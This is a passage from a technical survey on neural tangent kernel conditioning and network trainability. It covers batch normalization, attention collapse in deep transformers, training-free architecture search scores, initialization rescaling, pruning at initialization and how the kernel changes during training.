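Larger eigenvalues alone would not be an advantage, because multiplying the structure matrix by ten also multiplies the gradient energy by ten and leaves the bounds on the loss unchanged. The bounds depend on the ratio of the eigenvalues, and in Qi's experiment that ratio improves with depth even in the plain networks, which become hard to train. The angle calculation probably explains the benefit of skip connections better. Skip connections preserve the differences between inputs, which affect the off-diagonal blocks of the tangent kernel and don't appear in any single structure matrix.

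### Batch normalization keeps inputs apart and makes gradients grow

For each unit, batch normalization subtracts the mean over a batch of $m$ examples and divides by the standard deviation. Afterwards, each unit's values sum to zero and their squares sum to $m$, so the average product over pairs of different examples is $-1/(m-1)$. The examples therefore cannot all have the same representation, however deep the network is.

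This rule alone doesn't exclude every kind of collapse, since half the batch could sit at one point and the other half at the opposite point. But in a wide random network, nearly identical examples also move apart from layer to layer.

Suppose the batch is large and its examples are nearly uncorrelated after normalization. A ReLU then produces values with mean square ½ and mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The next weight matrix multiplies both parts by its variance $\sigma_w^2$. Normalization subtracts the part that all examples share and divides by the standard deviation of the rest, whose variance is $\sigma_w^2(\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi})$. The squared gradient therefore changes by

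$$\chi=\frac{\tfrac12\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_w^2\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi}\right)}=\frac{\pi}{\pi-1}\approx1.47$$

per layer. The weight variance cancels, so no choice of $\sigma_w^2$ can fix this. After 50 layers the squared gradient has grown 200-million-fold.

Other activation functions don't avoid the problem. In general,

$$\chi=\frac{\mathbb E[\phi'(u)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}[\phi(u)]},$$

where $u$ is a standard Gaussian number. The Poincaré inequality says that this ratio is at least 1, with equality only if $\phi$ is linear. Batch normalization therefore puts every nonlinear plain network in the chaotic phase, just as the centering and rescaling proposed by Jacot and colleagues does. NormReLU's much smaller factor may help explain why it trained faster than batch-normalized ReLU.

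Exploding gradients don't rule out training if the step size is small enough, but skip connections work better here. When each branch consists of normalization, a ReLU and a weight matrix, every branch adds about the same variance to the signal. After $l$ blocks, the signal's variance is therefore about $l$ times the variance one branch adds. The next normalization divides by this variance, which reduces the branch's gradient factor to about $1.47/l$. The skip path adds 1 to this factor, and the product of the factors $1+1.47/l$ over $L$ blocks grows like $L^{1.47}$. After 100 blocks it is about 670, compared with $4\times10^{16}$ for 100 batch-normalized layers without skips.

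Normalization inside the branch therefore makes later branches contribute less, with no need to choose $s$. Tarnowski and colleagues found that batch normalization changes only the value of $\gamma$ in their spectrum formula, though they did not derive how the signal's variance changes with depth. By the estimate above, $\gamma$ grows only like $\log L$.

Most transformers use layer normalization, which rescales each vector separately using the mean and standard deviation of its own entries. This controls the size of the signal but cannot keep two vectors apart, since identical vectors stay identical.

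### Two ways attention can fail

A transformer processes a sequence of $T$ vectors, called tokens, which typically stand for words or parts of words. Attention lets each token collect information from the others. For tokens $X_1,\dots,X_T$ of width $N$, it computes a score for each pair, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average:

$$a_{ts}=\frac{(W_QX_t)\cdot(W_KX_s)}{\sqrt N},\qquad A_{ts}=\frac{e^{a_{ts}}}{\sum_r e^{a_{tr}}},\qquad \text{output}_t=\sum_s A_{ts}W_VX_s.$$

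The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the query, key and value weights. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, analyzed transformers with long sequences at initialization. They write the standard deviation of the scores as $\beta\sqrt{\log T}$, where $\beta$ depends on the size of the query and key weights.

**Rank collapse** happens when $\beta$ is small. The scores are then similar, so each token takes nearly the same average over the sequence and the outputs are nearly identical. The matrix of token vectors is then close to rank one. Giorlandino and Goldt cite a 2021 proof that networks made only of attention layers collapse doubly exponentially with depth.

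**Entropy collapse** happens when $\beta$ is large. A few high scores then dominate the sum, so each token attends to very few others. The name refers to the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how widely they are spread.

The boundary between the two follows from counting scores. If the tokens are perpendicular and normalized, the scores are independent Gaussian numbers, and the largest of $T$ scores is about $\sqrt2\,\beta\log T$. The sum $\sum_r e^{a_{tr}}$ averages $T^{1+\beta^2/2}$, and most of this average comes from scores near $\beta^2\log T$. A typical sequence contains such scores only if they are below the largest one, which requires $\beta<\sqrt2$. Below this threshold, the attention is spread over roughly $T^{1-\beta^2/2}$ tokens, which is 32 tokens for a sequence of 1,024 at $\beta=1$. Above it, a handful of tokens get a share of the attention that doesn't shrink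 to zero as the sequence grows.

For tokens with an average cosine similarity of $\rho$, the threshold is

$$\beta_c=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\rho}}.$$

Giorlandino and Goldt obtained it by noticing that a row of attention weights has the same form as a model of disordered magnets from statistical physics. The transition is sharp only for infinitely long sequences. At practical lengths it is gradual, and Giorlandino and Goldt expect deviations to begin at about half of $\beta_c$.

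Sharp attention scores well on the usual measure of signal propagation because it keeps the tokens different, but it selects a few tokens arbitrarily, based on the random weights. In a one-layer transformer, Giorlandino and Goldt found that large initial query and key weights reduced the attention entropy to nearly zero, and the loss stayed high. They conclude that $\beta$ must be below the threshold and that skip connections are then needed to prevent rank collapse.

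### A trainability diagram for a 60-layer transformer

Suppose the skip path has strength $a$, so that a block outputs the attention result plus $aX_t$ and then normalizes. This is equivalent to a branch multiplier of $s=1/a$. When attention is spread out, the update of the average similarity simplifies to

$$\frac{\rho'}{1-\rho'}=\left(1+\frac{\sigma_v^2}{a^2}\right)\frac{\rho}{1-\rho},$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ is the value weights' variance multiplied by $N$. Each attention layer multiplies the odds $\rho/(1-\rho)$ by a fixed factor. Over $L$ layers the factor is about $e^{\sigma_v^2L/a^2}$, so preventing collapse at any depth requires $a$ to grow like $\sqrt L$. This is the same rule as $s=1/\sqrt L$ for ordinary residual branches.

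A full transformer block also has a small feedforward network, whose ReLU units make tokens somewhat more alike. Giorlandino and Goldt combine all the parts into a short algorithm that tracks the average squared length of the tokens and the average product of two of them. Running it for many values of $\beta$ and $a$ gives a diagram with three regions. For a 60-layer model of the BERT type (an encoder that predicts masked-out words), entropy collapse occurs above $\beta=\sqrt2$. Below that line, the model is trainable if the skip path is strong enough; otherwise, rank collapse occurs. The required skip strength increases with depth, but the threshold for $\beta$ does not.

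They tested the diagram by training models for one epoch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories:

| Layers | $\beta$ | Skip strength $a$ | Predicted region | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.5 and 2 | trainable | trained |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1 | rank collapse | failed |
| 12 | 1.8 | 1, 1.5 and 2 | entropy collapse | failed |

The value $\beta=0.02$ is the default initialization in a widely used software library, and $a=1$ is the standard skip connection. A 60-layer model with ordinary settings therefore failed to train, and raising $a$ to 1.5 was enough to fix this. For this test's settings and initially perpendicular tokens, their algorithm gives a final similarity above 0.999 for $a=1$, about 0.93 for $a=1.5$ and about 0.73 for $a=2$. Since the model trained at $a=1.5$, tokens can evidently become quite similar before training fails.

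The entropy-collapse runs used only 12 layers to rule out rank collapse as the cause of failure. This isolates the effect of $\beta$ but leaves the entropy-collapse boundary untested at 60 layers. None of the six settings tested is very close to a predicted boundary, so the results support the three regions better than the exact lines between them. All the runs also used the same learning rate.

In the recommended region, the gradients of the query and key weights at initialization vanish as sequences get longer, because attention is nearly uniform and small changes in the scores hardly affect the average. The printed formula for the squared gradient must contain an error, since it can be negative for perpendicular tokens and sharp attention, but a direct calculation gives the same vanishing below the threshold. Training still works because the token embeddings receive gradients through the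 skip connections. After the first updates, the tokens no longer have the symmetric arrangement that the calculation assumes, and the query and key weights can begin to learn.

Two design choices delay rank collapse. The first is to normalize at the start of each branch instead of after the addition. The signal on the skip path then grows with depth, so later branches contribute less, as in a batch-normalized residual network. In the theory, collapse then occurs much later. The second is to subtract the average value vector from the attention output, which removes the shared component that makes tokens alike. In preliminary tests with 30 layers, models with this change trained in settings where ordinary attention failed.

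The theory fits encoders best, because it assumes that every token can attend to the whole sequence. In a model that generates text from left to right, the early tokens can attend to little context and stay distinct, so collapse can affect only the later tokens of a long sequence.

### Limits of very deep transformers

Two papers from 2026 study transformers in the limit of infinite depth. Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, consider attention-only networks with independent random weights in every layer. Each block averages the outputs of $H$ attention heads (parallel copies with separate weights), multiplies the average by $s$, adds it to the skip path and normalizes. For small $s$, the tokens' path through the layers approaches a random motion on a sphere. With Gaussian weights, the amount of motion depends on

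$$\tau=\frac{s^2L}{H}.$$

If $\tau$ stays constant as $L$ grows, the network has a limit that is neither frozen nor pure noise. For a fixed number of heads, this again requires $s\propto1/\sqrt L$. Averaging over more heads reduces the noise and allows larger steps.

When attention is nearly uniform and the tokens are wide, Koubbi and colleagues prove that the average similarity $\rho$ closely follows

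$$\frac{d\rho}{d\tau}=\rho(1-\rho).$$

Its solution multiplies the odds $\rho/(1-\rho)$ by $e^\tau$, which matches the rule from Giorlandino and Goldt's algorithm. With one head and $s=1/\sqrt L$, an average similarity of 0.1 rises to 0.23 whatever the network's depth. With $s=0.5$ and 100 layers, $\tau$ is 25 and the tokens are nearly identical. Tokens can therefore cluster even when each layer has independent weights and no layer was designed to pull them together.

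Very sharp attention slows the clustering. Koubbi and colleagues prove that, for long sequences and a nearly uniform spread of tokens, the similarity of two tokens hardly changes until $\tau$ is comparable to the width. But their analysis covers only the forward pass, and entropy collapse occurred in Giorlandino and Goldt's models when attention was sharp, so a network that keeps its tokens distinct at initialization may still be untrainable.

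*Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) studies training itself. Its model has infinitely many layers and heads, and each branch has size $1/L$ instead of $1/\sqrt L$. At this smaller size, independent random branches cancel almost completely and only effects coordinated across heads or layers add up, so the tokens follow a smooth, deterministic path.

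They prove that gradient flow converges exponentially fast to a global minimum if the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the value weights is positive at initialization and the initial loss is small enough. The argument resembles the one for very wide networks, because a small initial loss lets training finish before the kernel has changed much.

The kernel condition comes down to whether attention can tell the training sequences apart. For each sequence, take the function

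$$\Lambda(k)=\log\left(\frac1T\sum_{s=1}^T e^{k\cdot X_s}\right).$$

Barboni and colleagues show that the kernel is positive exactly when no combination of these functions, one per training sequence, reduces to a constant plus a linear function of $k$. The condition fails if one sequence can be obtained from another by adding the same vector to every token, because their functions then differ by a linear term. Sequences of randomly drawn tokens almost surely satisfy it. The requirement that the initial loss be small is more restrictive, since a randomly initialized transformer usually starts with a loss close to that of guessing.

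## Using measurements at initialization to predict or choose trainable networks

The infinite-width formulas cover only fairly regular architectures, and the trainability diagram for transformers applies to one family of designs. *Training-Free Neural Active Learning with Initialization-Robustness Guarantees* (2023) points out that even the standard software for infinite-width kernels can't handle max-pooling layers or batch normalization in arbitrary places. For other networks, researchers compute the matrices numerically from one random initialization and use them to compare architectures, rescale the initial weights or decide which weights to remove.

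### Computing the kernel of a real network

The direct way to compute the structure matrix $A_x$ is to run backpropagation once for each of the $d$ outputs, which gives the rows of the parameter Jacobian $J$, and then multiply $J$ by its transpose. For a 1,000-class classifier with 25 million parameters, $J$ takes up 100 gigabytes for a single image.

Computing $A_x$ without storing $J$ saves memory. One backward pass turns a vector $v$ into $J^\top v$, and one forward pass that carries derivatives along turns this into $JJ^\top v = A_xv$. Repeating the procedure for each of the $d$ unit vectors gives the columns of $A_x$. Power iteration, which starts with a random vector and repeatedly applies the procedure to the result, gives only $\lambda_{\max}$.

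Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022), in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out how much computation both methods need for a batch of $m$ examples, and added a third method that uses the structure of each layer. In a fully connected network, the third method amounts to the layer formula for the structure matrix, which needs no gradients of individual weights. The table gives the leading terms for the number of operations, without constant factors. Its numerical examples are for networks with 10 outputs and 10 layers of width 1,000.

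| Method | Operations | One input | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply Jacobians | $m^2d^2LN^2$ | $10^9$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Kernel-vector products | $m^2dLN^2$ | $10^8$ | $10^{11}$ |
| Layer structure | $mdLN^2+m^2d^2LN$ | $10^8$ | $4\times10^9$ |

Earlier architecture searches saved time by taking the gradient of a single number, either one output or the sum of all outputs. Novak and colleagues warn that this makes the scores less accurate. The sum is an odd choice under cross-entropy because it measures equal shifts in all outputs, which don't affect the loss. This shortcut does little harm in very wide networks, where all outputs have the same kernel and their gradients are nearly perpendicular.

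### Layer-to-layer Jacobians by random projection

Let $B$ be the Jacobian of one layer with respect to the layer below, and let $v$ be a vector of $N$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. One backward pass through the layer gives $B^\top v$, and

$$\frac1N\,\mathbb E\,\|B^\top v\|^2=\frac1N\,\mathrm{trace}(BB^\top),$$

which is the mean squared singular value of $B$. The same trick with $J$ in place of $B$ gives the sum of the eigenvalues of $A_x$.

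Estimating the mean squared singular value from a single random vector gives a relative error of about $\sqrt{2(1+v_B)/N}$, where $v_B$ is the variance of the squared singular values when their mean is 1. For one ReLU layer with Gaussian weights, $v_B=2$, so the error is 15% at width 256. For 100 such layers measured together, $v_B=200$ and the error is 125%. Measuring each layer separately is therefore much more reliable, and averaging over $k$ random vectors reduces the error by a factor of $\sqrt k$. These estimates don't detect a few very small singular values, because those barely affect the mean.

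### Batch size, random seed and precision

The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) warns that the condition number of a small batch is noisy and possibly biased. The bias is downward, because the kernel of a batch is a block of the full kernel and so, as with a structure matrix, its condition number can't exceed that of the whole. If all gradients have the same length and every pair has a cosine of 0.1, the condition number is 4.6 for 32 examples, 29 for 256 and about 5,600 for 50,000. A small batch will also usually miss pairs of near-duplicate images, which push the smallest eigenvalue of the full kernel towards zero.

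The random seed matters more when a network is deep relative to its width, because the kernel then varies between initializations. Averaging measurements over several initializations gives a better estimate for the architecture, but the average can mislead about a particular run, which depends on its own initialization.

Measurements at initialization can depend on whether batch normalization is in training or evaluation mode. In training mode, each example's output depends on the rest of the batch. In evaluation mode, the layer uses a stored mean and variance, which PyTorch sets to 0 and 1 at the start, so normalization initially does nothing. *Demystifying the Neural Tangent Kernel from a Practical Perspective* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2022) found no agreement on which mode to use. The condition number generally predicted accuracy better when measured in evaluation mode, even though the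 networks train with normalization on.

Rounding errors also limit how large a condition number can be measured. In 32-bit arithmetic, the computed eigenvalues have errors of at least roughly $6\times10^{-8}\lambda_{\max}$, so a computed condition number above about $10^7$ is meaningless, and the smallest computed eigenvalue may be negative. With the 16-bit format bfloat16, the limit is a few hundred. Computing the singular values of $\mathcal J$ without forming $K$ makes it possible to measure much larger condition numbers, because the condition number of $K$ is the square of that of $\mathcal J$.

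### TE-NAS: ranking architectures by condition number

Neural architecture search looks for the best network in a large set of designs. Training every candidate takes a lot of computing, which a score that works at initialization would reduce. Chen, Gong and Wang (2021), in *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours*, proposed TE-NAS, which uses two such scores. It measures trainability by the condition number of the tangent kernel, and expressivity by the number of linear regions of a ReLU network, which correspond to the different on-off patterns of its units.

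The scores were tested on NAS-Bench-201, a database of 15,625 small convolutional networks with known test accuracies. The networks differ in the operation on each connection of a repeated cell: nothing, a skip connection, one of two convolutions, or average pooling. Kendall's tau is the share of network pairs in the same order on both measures minus the share in the opposite order. Tau between condition number and test accuracy was −0.42, so the network with the lower condition number was more accurate in about 71% of pairs. Tau between the number of linear regions and test accuracy was 0.5.

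The search starts with a network that contains every operation on every connection. In each round, TE-NAS tries removing each operation in turn and measures how the two scores change. It ranks the operations by each score, adds the two ranks, and drops the least useful operation from every connection. Most of the improvement in conditioning comes early in the search.

On NAS-Bench-201 this took about half an hour on one graphics card:

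| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet-16-120 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by TE-NAS | 93.9% | 71.2% | 42.4% |
| Standard ResNet | 94.0% | 70.9% | 43.6% |
| Best in the database | 94.4% | 73.5% | 47.3% |

TE-NAS clearly beat several slower search methods, but on average its networks were no better than a ResNet, which requires no search. In the larger DARTS search space, it found a network with 2.63% test error on CIFAR-10, close to the best results at the time.

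### Other search spaces and the parameter-count baseline

Mok and colleagues reproduced the correlation on NAS-Bench-201 and then tested the condition number in other search spaces, using 1,000 networks from each. On NAS-Bench-101, a larger collection of convolutional networks, tau was 0.09 (with the sign reversed so that positive values are good). In four other spaces it ranged from 0.01 to 0.16. At 0.01, the score ranks about 51% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

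They also tested two scores based on the kernel's size. The first is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This score is justified by the fact that $\lambda_{\min}$ cannot exceed the norm, but a kernel with a large norm can still have a small $\lambda_{\min}$. For example, a kernel with every entry equal to 1 has norm $n$ and $\lambda_{\min}=0$. The second is the kernel's average entry, which a 2021 method called KNAS uses. For gradients of a given length, this average rises as the gradients overlap more, which also worsens the conditioning. Both scores had slightly negative correlations with accuracy in two of the search spaces. With Gaussian initial weights, their correlations on NAS-Bench-201 also dropped almost to zero, while the condition number's correlation was less affected.

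In *When Training-Free NAS Meets Vision Transformers*, Zhou and Zhu (2024) found that kernel scores didn't work for vision transformers. Their explanation is that the kernel mostly measures how well a network learns smooth, low-frequency patterns.

Researchers have proposed many other training-free scores:

- Mellor, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Architecture Search without Training*, record which ReLU units are on for each image in a batch. Their score, known as NASWOT, is higher when the patterns differ more between images.
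- *NASI* (2021) approximates the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues, which measures the overall response but not the conditioning.
- ZiCo is higher when gradients are large compared with their variation between batches.
- SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow began as methods for removing weights. *Unifying and Boosting Gradient-Based Training-Free Neural Architecture Search* (2022) describes how researchers found that such pruning scores also correlated with accuracy across architectures.

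Any such score needs to beat a trivial alternative, such as the number of parameters. *Connection Sensitivity Matters for Training-free DARTS* (2021) notes that most of these scores correlate strongly with the number of parameters and so favor large networks. In *CoRA-NAS* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues compared them with the parameter count in four search spaces. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare how networks rank on each measure with how they rank on final test accuracy.

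| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS (several vision tasks) | NATS size space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| TE-NAS | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| NASWOT | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| SNIP | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| GraSP | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| SynFlow | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| ZiCo | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| CoRA-Rank (five scores combined) | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
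| CoRA-Refine (adds brief training) | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

TE-NAS did worse than a parameter count in all four spaces, including the one Chen and colleagues used to support it. Its result in the size space is unsurprising because those networks have the same wiring and differ only in width, which hardly affects the condition number of a wide network.

Yang and colleagues conclude that no single score robustly beats the parameter count, but in their table ZiCo beats it in all four spaces, though by only 0.02 in the size space. *FENAS* (2026) also reports that the reliability of any one score depends heavily on the dataset and search space. The weakness Mok and colleagues found in 2022 therefore remains, but combining scores gives much better rankings than the condition number alone.

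A little training also improves predictions. CoRA-Refine trains about 6% of the networks for about 15% of the usual time and uses their early progress to correct the ranking of all the others. This raised the correlation in the size space from 0.75 to 0.89. On a collection of recurrent language networks, the best score at initialization had a correlation of only about 0.3, compared with about 0.92 for validation loss after eight epochs. Mok and colleagues had similarly found that, after a single epoch, a score for how well the kernel matches the labels reached a tau between 0.31 and 0.42 outside NAS-Bench-201. They attribute the weakness of scores at initialization to changes in the kernel early in training.

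### Ruling out failures is easier than ranking successes

A score can have a respectable correlation without distinguishing between good networks. Suppose 30% of networks fail, and a score separates them perfectly from the rest but is random within each group. The score correctly ranks every pair with one failure and one success, and these make up $2\times0.3\times0.7=42\%$ of all pairs. Among the remaining pairs, correct and incorrect rankings cancel out on average, so tau is 0.42, the same size as Chen and colleagues found for the condition number.

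Mok and colleagues provide some evidence that this is part of what happens. When they divided NAS-Bench-201 into tenths by accuracy, the correlation within most tenths varied greatly depending on which networks they sampled. The database also contains many networks that do little better than guessing. A sample of 200 low-accuracy networks averaged 11.55% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. In some cells, the option "nothing" cuts every path from input to output, and those cells can be identified without computing a kernel.

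The condition number can still be useful as a filter. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* argues that architecture search needs a score mainly to discard very poor candidates, and that almost any positive correlation is enough for this. But the condition number offers little help in choosing among good networks.

These correlations are also with test accuracy, which measures trainability only indirectly. Xiao and colleagues' chaotic networks, for example, fit their training data perfectly but generalized no better than chance. A low correlation with test accuracy therefore doesn't refute the link between conditioning and training speed.

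### Predicting how long training takes

Zancato, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Training Time Without Training*, tested that link more directly. They predicted how many steps a network would need to bring its loss below a given threshold. They measured the tangent kernel at the start and solved the training equations as if it stayed fixed. For a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet classification, they compared predicted and actual times on several new tasks. The predictions were accurate to within 20%, according to *Predicting the Encoding Error of SIRENs* (2024). However, these networks started from trained weights, which usually move little during fine-tuning, so the result is weaker evidence about networks that start from random weights.

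The SIREN paper reports a failure of the same method. A SIREN is a network with sine activations, in this case trained to reproduce a single image. With the initial kernel, the equations predicted that the network would learn little more than the image's average color, as one would expect from a kernel dominated by its constant eigenvector, along which all outputs change equally. With a kernel measured after about 128 steps, they predicted that training would diverge. The paper attributes the failure to the networks having too few parameters for the number of pixels.

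A simpler estimate of training speed is $e^\top Ke$, where $e$ is the initial error. *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning* (Deshpande, Achille and colleagues, 2021) suggests using it to choose a pretrained model. It equals $n^2$ times the squared length of the training loss gradient, so ordinary backpropagation can compute it without forming the kernel. But it describes only the initial speed, and a network can start quickly and then spend most of its training reducing the error along the slow eigenvectors.

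### Adjusting the initial weights

One can use a measurement to correct the initialization instead of rejecting the network. If a ReLU layer multiplies the squared gradient by 1/6, as with PyTorch's default weights, multiplying the weights by $\sqrt6$ brings the factor to 1 and reproduces He initialization. For tanh, rescaling one layer also changes the signal size in the layers above, so the procedure takes several rounds. In 2022, Tianyu He, Darshil Doshi and Andrey Gromov automated this for more general architectures with a method called AutoInit. It measures the Jacobian between neighboring blocks and uses gradient descent to bring the mean squared singular values to 1. They reported good results on image tasks with a residual network and with VGG, a convolutional network without skip connections.

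GradInit, which Chen Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives each weight matrix an adjustable multiplier. It takes one trial step with the chosen optimizer and learning rate, then tunes the multipliers to minimize the loss after that step. A limit on the gradient's size keeps the multipliers from growing too large. With GradInit, the original transformer for translation trained without warmup, the usual initial period of small learning rates.

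Novak and colleagues name MetaInit (Dauphin and Schoenholz, 2019) among the methods inspired by work on the kernel's conditioning. MetaInit tunes the sizes of the weight matrices to reduce the gradient quotient,

$$\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^P\left|\frac{(Hg)_i}{g_i}\right|,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the Hessian. (The published formula also includes a small constant to avoid division by zero.) The quotient estimates how much a gradient step of size 1 would change each entry of the gradient, relative to its current value. In the quadratic with curvatures 1 and 100, it is 50.5 everywhere. Dividing that loss by 100 reduces the quotient to 0.505, but the condition number remains 100, so a low gradient quotient doesn't guarantee good conditioning. In the 2019 experiments, MetaInit repaired badly scaled starts and worked better than normalization for CIFAR-10 networks without skip connections.

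All three methods only rescale whole weight matrices or blocks, so they can't turn a Gaussian matrix into an orthogonal one. They also don't guarantee that a deep network keeps different inputs apart. Tuning the average layer Jacobian can therefore remove one cause of failure but can't ensure success, as Caesar's 96-layer networks with $\chi=1$ showed.

Georgiev, Franken and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Stable Ranks in Deep Nets*, change the shape of the spectrum by sampling weight matrices with a chosen largest singular value $s$ and stable rank $r$. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared. It is about $N/4$ for a square Gaussian matrix and $N$, the maximum, for an orthogonal matrix. They report that choosing the stable rank can speed up convergence. But the weight variance is $\sigma_w^2=s^2r/N$, so changing $r$ at a fixed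 $s$ also changes the size of the signal and gradients. A speed-up found this way therefore cannot be attributed to the shape of the spectrum alone.

In *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant*, Xianbiao Qi, Wang and Zhang (2023) recommend considering a network's Lipschitz constant when choosing its initial weights. This constant is the largest factor by which the network can multiply the distance between two inputs. The paper describes SGD as highly sensitive to the constant and Adam as robust to it. Limiting the constant protects against exploding gradients but not vanishing ones, since a network that outputs zero for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero.

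### Removing weights before training

Pruning at initialization permanently sets most weights to zero and trains the rest, which could save memory and computing time. Three scores estimate each weight's contribution in different ways.

**SNIP** (2018) keeps the weights with the largest $|\theta_ig_i|$, a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if weight $i$ were set to zero.

**GraSP** (2020) is a pruning method meant to preserve the gradient. Setting $\theta_i$ to zero changes the squared gradient length by about $-2\theta_i(Hg)_i$, and GraSP removes the weights for which this change is most positive. Since $\|\nabla F\|^2=e^\top Ke/n^2$, this preserves the kernel only along the current error. A large gradient may also come from a few steep directions, which don't help training along the slow ones.

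**SynFlow** (2020) needs no data. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in a vector of ones and adds up the outputs:

$$R=\mathbf 1^\top|W^L|\cdots|W^1|\mathbf 1.$$

A weight's score is $\theta_i\,\partial R/\partial\theta_i$. Because $R$ is proportional to the weights of each layer, the scores in every layer add up to $R$. Weights in larger layers therefore have smaller scores on average.

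Pruning in a single step can destroy a network when every layer has the same total score. Suppose one layer has 1,000,000 weights and another has 10,000, and the scores are equal within each layer. Each weight in the small layer then scores 100 times higher than each weight in the large one. Keeping the top 0.9% of weights removes the large layer entirely, so no signal gets through. SynFlow avoids this by pruning in many small rounds and recalculating the scores each time. As the large layer shrinks, the scores of its remaining weights rise. Once both layers have 10,000 weights, they shrink together until about 4,500 weights remain in each.

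The formula for $R$ also explains why SynFlow ranks architectures much as a parameter count does. For Gaussian layers of equal width, $R$ is roughly $N(0.8\,\sigma_w\sqrt N)^L$, which grows rapidly with width and, unless the network is very narrow, with depth.

Other methods use the tangent kernel. Neural Tangent Transfer (2020) searches for a sparse network whose kernel and outputs match those of the full network. NTK-SAP (2023) is designed to preserve the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues. It estimates this sum without computing the kernel, by making small random changes to the weights and measuring how much the outputs change. Preserving the sum doesn't preserve the condition number, since a few large eigenvalues can make up most of the sum.

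In 2021, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues compared SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow on image classifiers. All three gave higher test accuracy than removing weights at random, but lower accuracy than training first and then removing the smallest weights. The researchers then shuffled the positions of the surviving weights within each layer, and separately drew new initial values for them. Neither change reduced accuracy. The methods therefore helped by setting how many weights to keep in each layer, and their scores for individual weights added no measurable benefit.

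## How the spectrum changes once training begins

A score computed at initialization describes the tangent kernel only at step zero. In the lazy regime the kernel hardly changes, so the fixed-kernel solution predicts the whole run. Outside that regime the kernel changes during training, and the network may later learn quickly along a direction that was slow at first.

### How a slow direction becomes fast

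Take a linear network with one hidden unit,

$$f(x)=c\,(z_1x_1+z_2x_2),$$

and two training examples: the input (10, 0) with target 0, and the input (0, 1) with target 1. Start with $c^2=0.1$ and $z_1=z_2=0$. As long as $z_1=0$, the kernel is

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}100\,c^2&0\\0&c^2+z_2^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues start at 10 and 0.1, and the whole error lies along the slow direction, the one with eigenvalue 0.1. But fitting the second example requires $cz_2=1$, so $z_2^2$ has to grow, and the smaller eigenvalue grows with it.

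Any $c$ gives a perfect fit with $z_2=1/c$, but the step size limits which of these fits gradient descent can converge to. Very small steps preserve the difference $c^2-z_2^2=0.1$ and lead to $c^2=1.05$. At larger step sizes that fit is unstable, so even a tiny error on the first example oscillates and grows, which pushes $c$ down until the largest eigenvalue is below the limit $2n/\eta$.

| Point in training | $c^2$ | Fast eigenvalue | Slow eigenvalue | Condition number | Alignment |
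|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Fit with very small steps | 1.05 | 105 | 2.0 | 52 | 0.02 |
| Fit at the stability limit, $\eta=0.1$ | 0.4 | 40 | 2.9 | 14 | 0.07 |
| Fit at the stability limit, $\eta=0.2$ | 0.2 | 20 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.25 |

The last column is the kernel-target alignment, $y^\top Ky/(\|y\|^2\|K\|_F)$, where $\|K\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. It is high when the labels lie along the leading eigenvectors.

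Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found the same pattern in larger networks. They trained a four-layer network on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, using several step sizes and stopping each run at about the same loss. Larger steps produced higher alignment. With a fixed step size $\eta$, the largest curvature usually climbs to about $2/\eta$ and then fluctuates around it, a regime known as the edge of stability. Between steps 72 and 120 of one run, alignment rose by a total of 0.057 while the curvature was falling and dropped by 0.015 while the curvature was rising. A small vision transformer behaved similarly.

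### How far the kernel moves in practice

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks normally up to some point, then continued with the kernel frozen. For ResNets on the CIFAR datasets, the kernel changed fastest in the first few epochs. A kernel taken after three or four epochs performed about three times better than the initial one. Freezing the kernel after 15% to 45% of training was enough to match the fully trained network.

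Later results also show that networks differ from their initial kernels. Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, found that adding a layer to a network and to its corresponding kernel affected their prediction errors differently. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that the last layer's kernel alignment rises during grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after fitting its training data.

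In the convolutional networks of Matveev and colleagues with the smallest depth-to-width ratios, the kernel mostly changed in overall size during training, which does not affect the condition number. At larger ratios, the kernel also rotated, but the critical and chaotic networks needed fewer steps, so change in the kernel does not necessarily slow training.

### Gradient size depends on the parametrization

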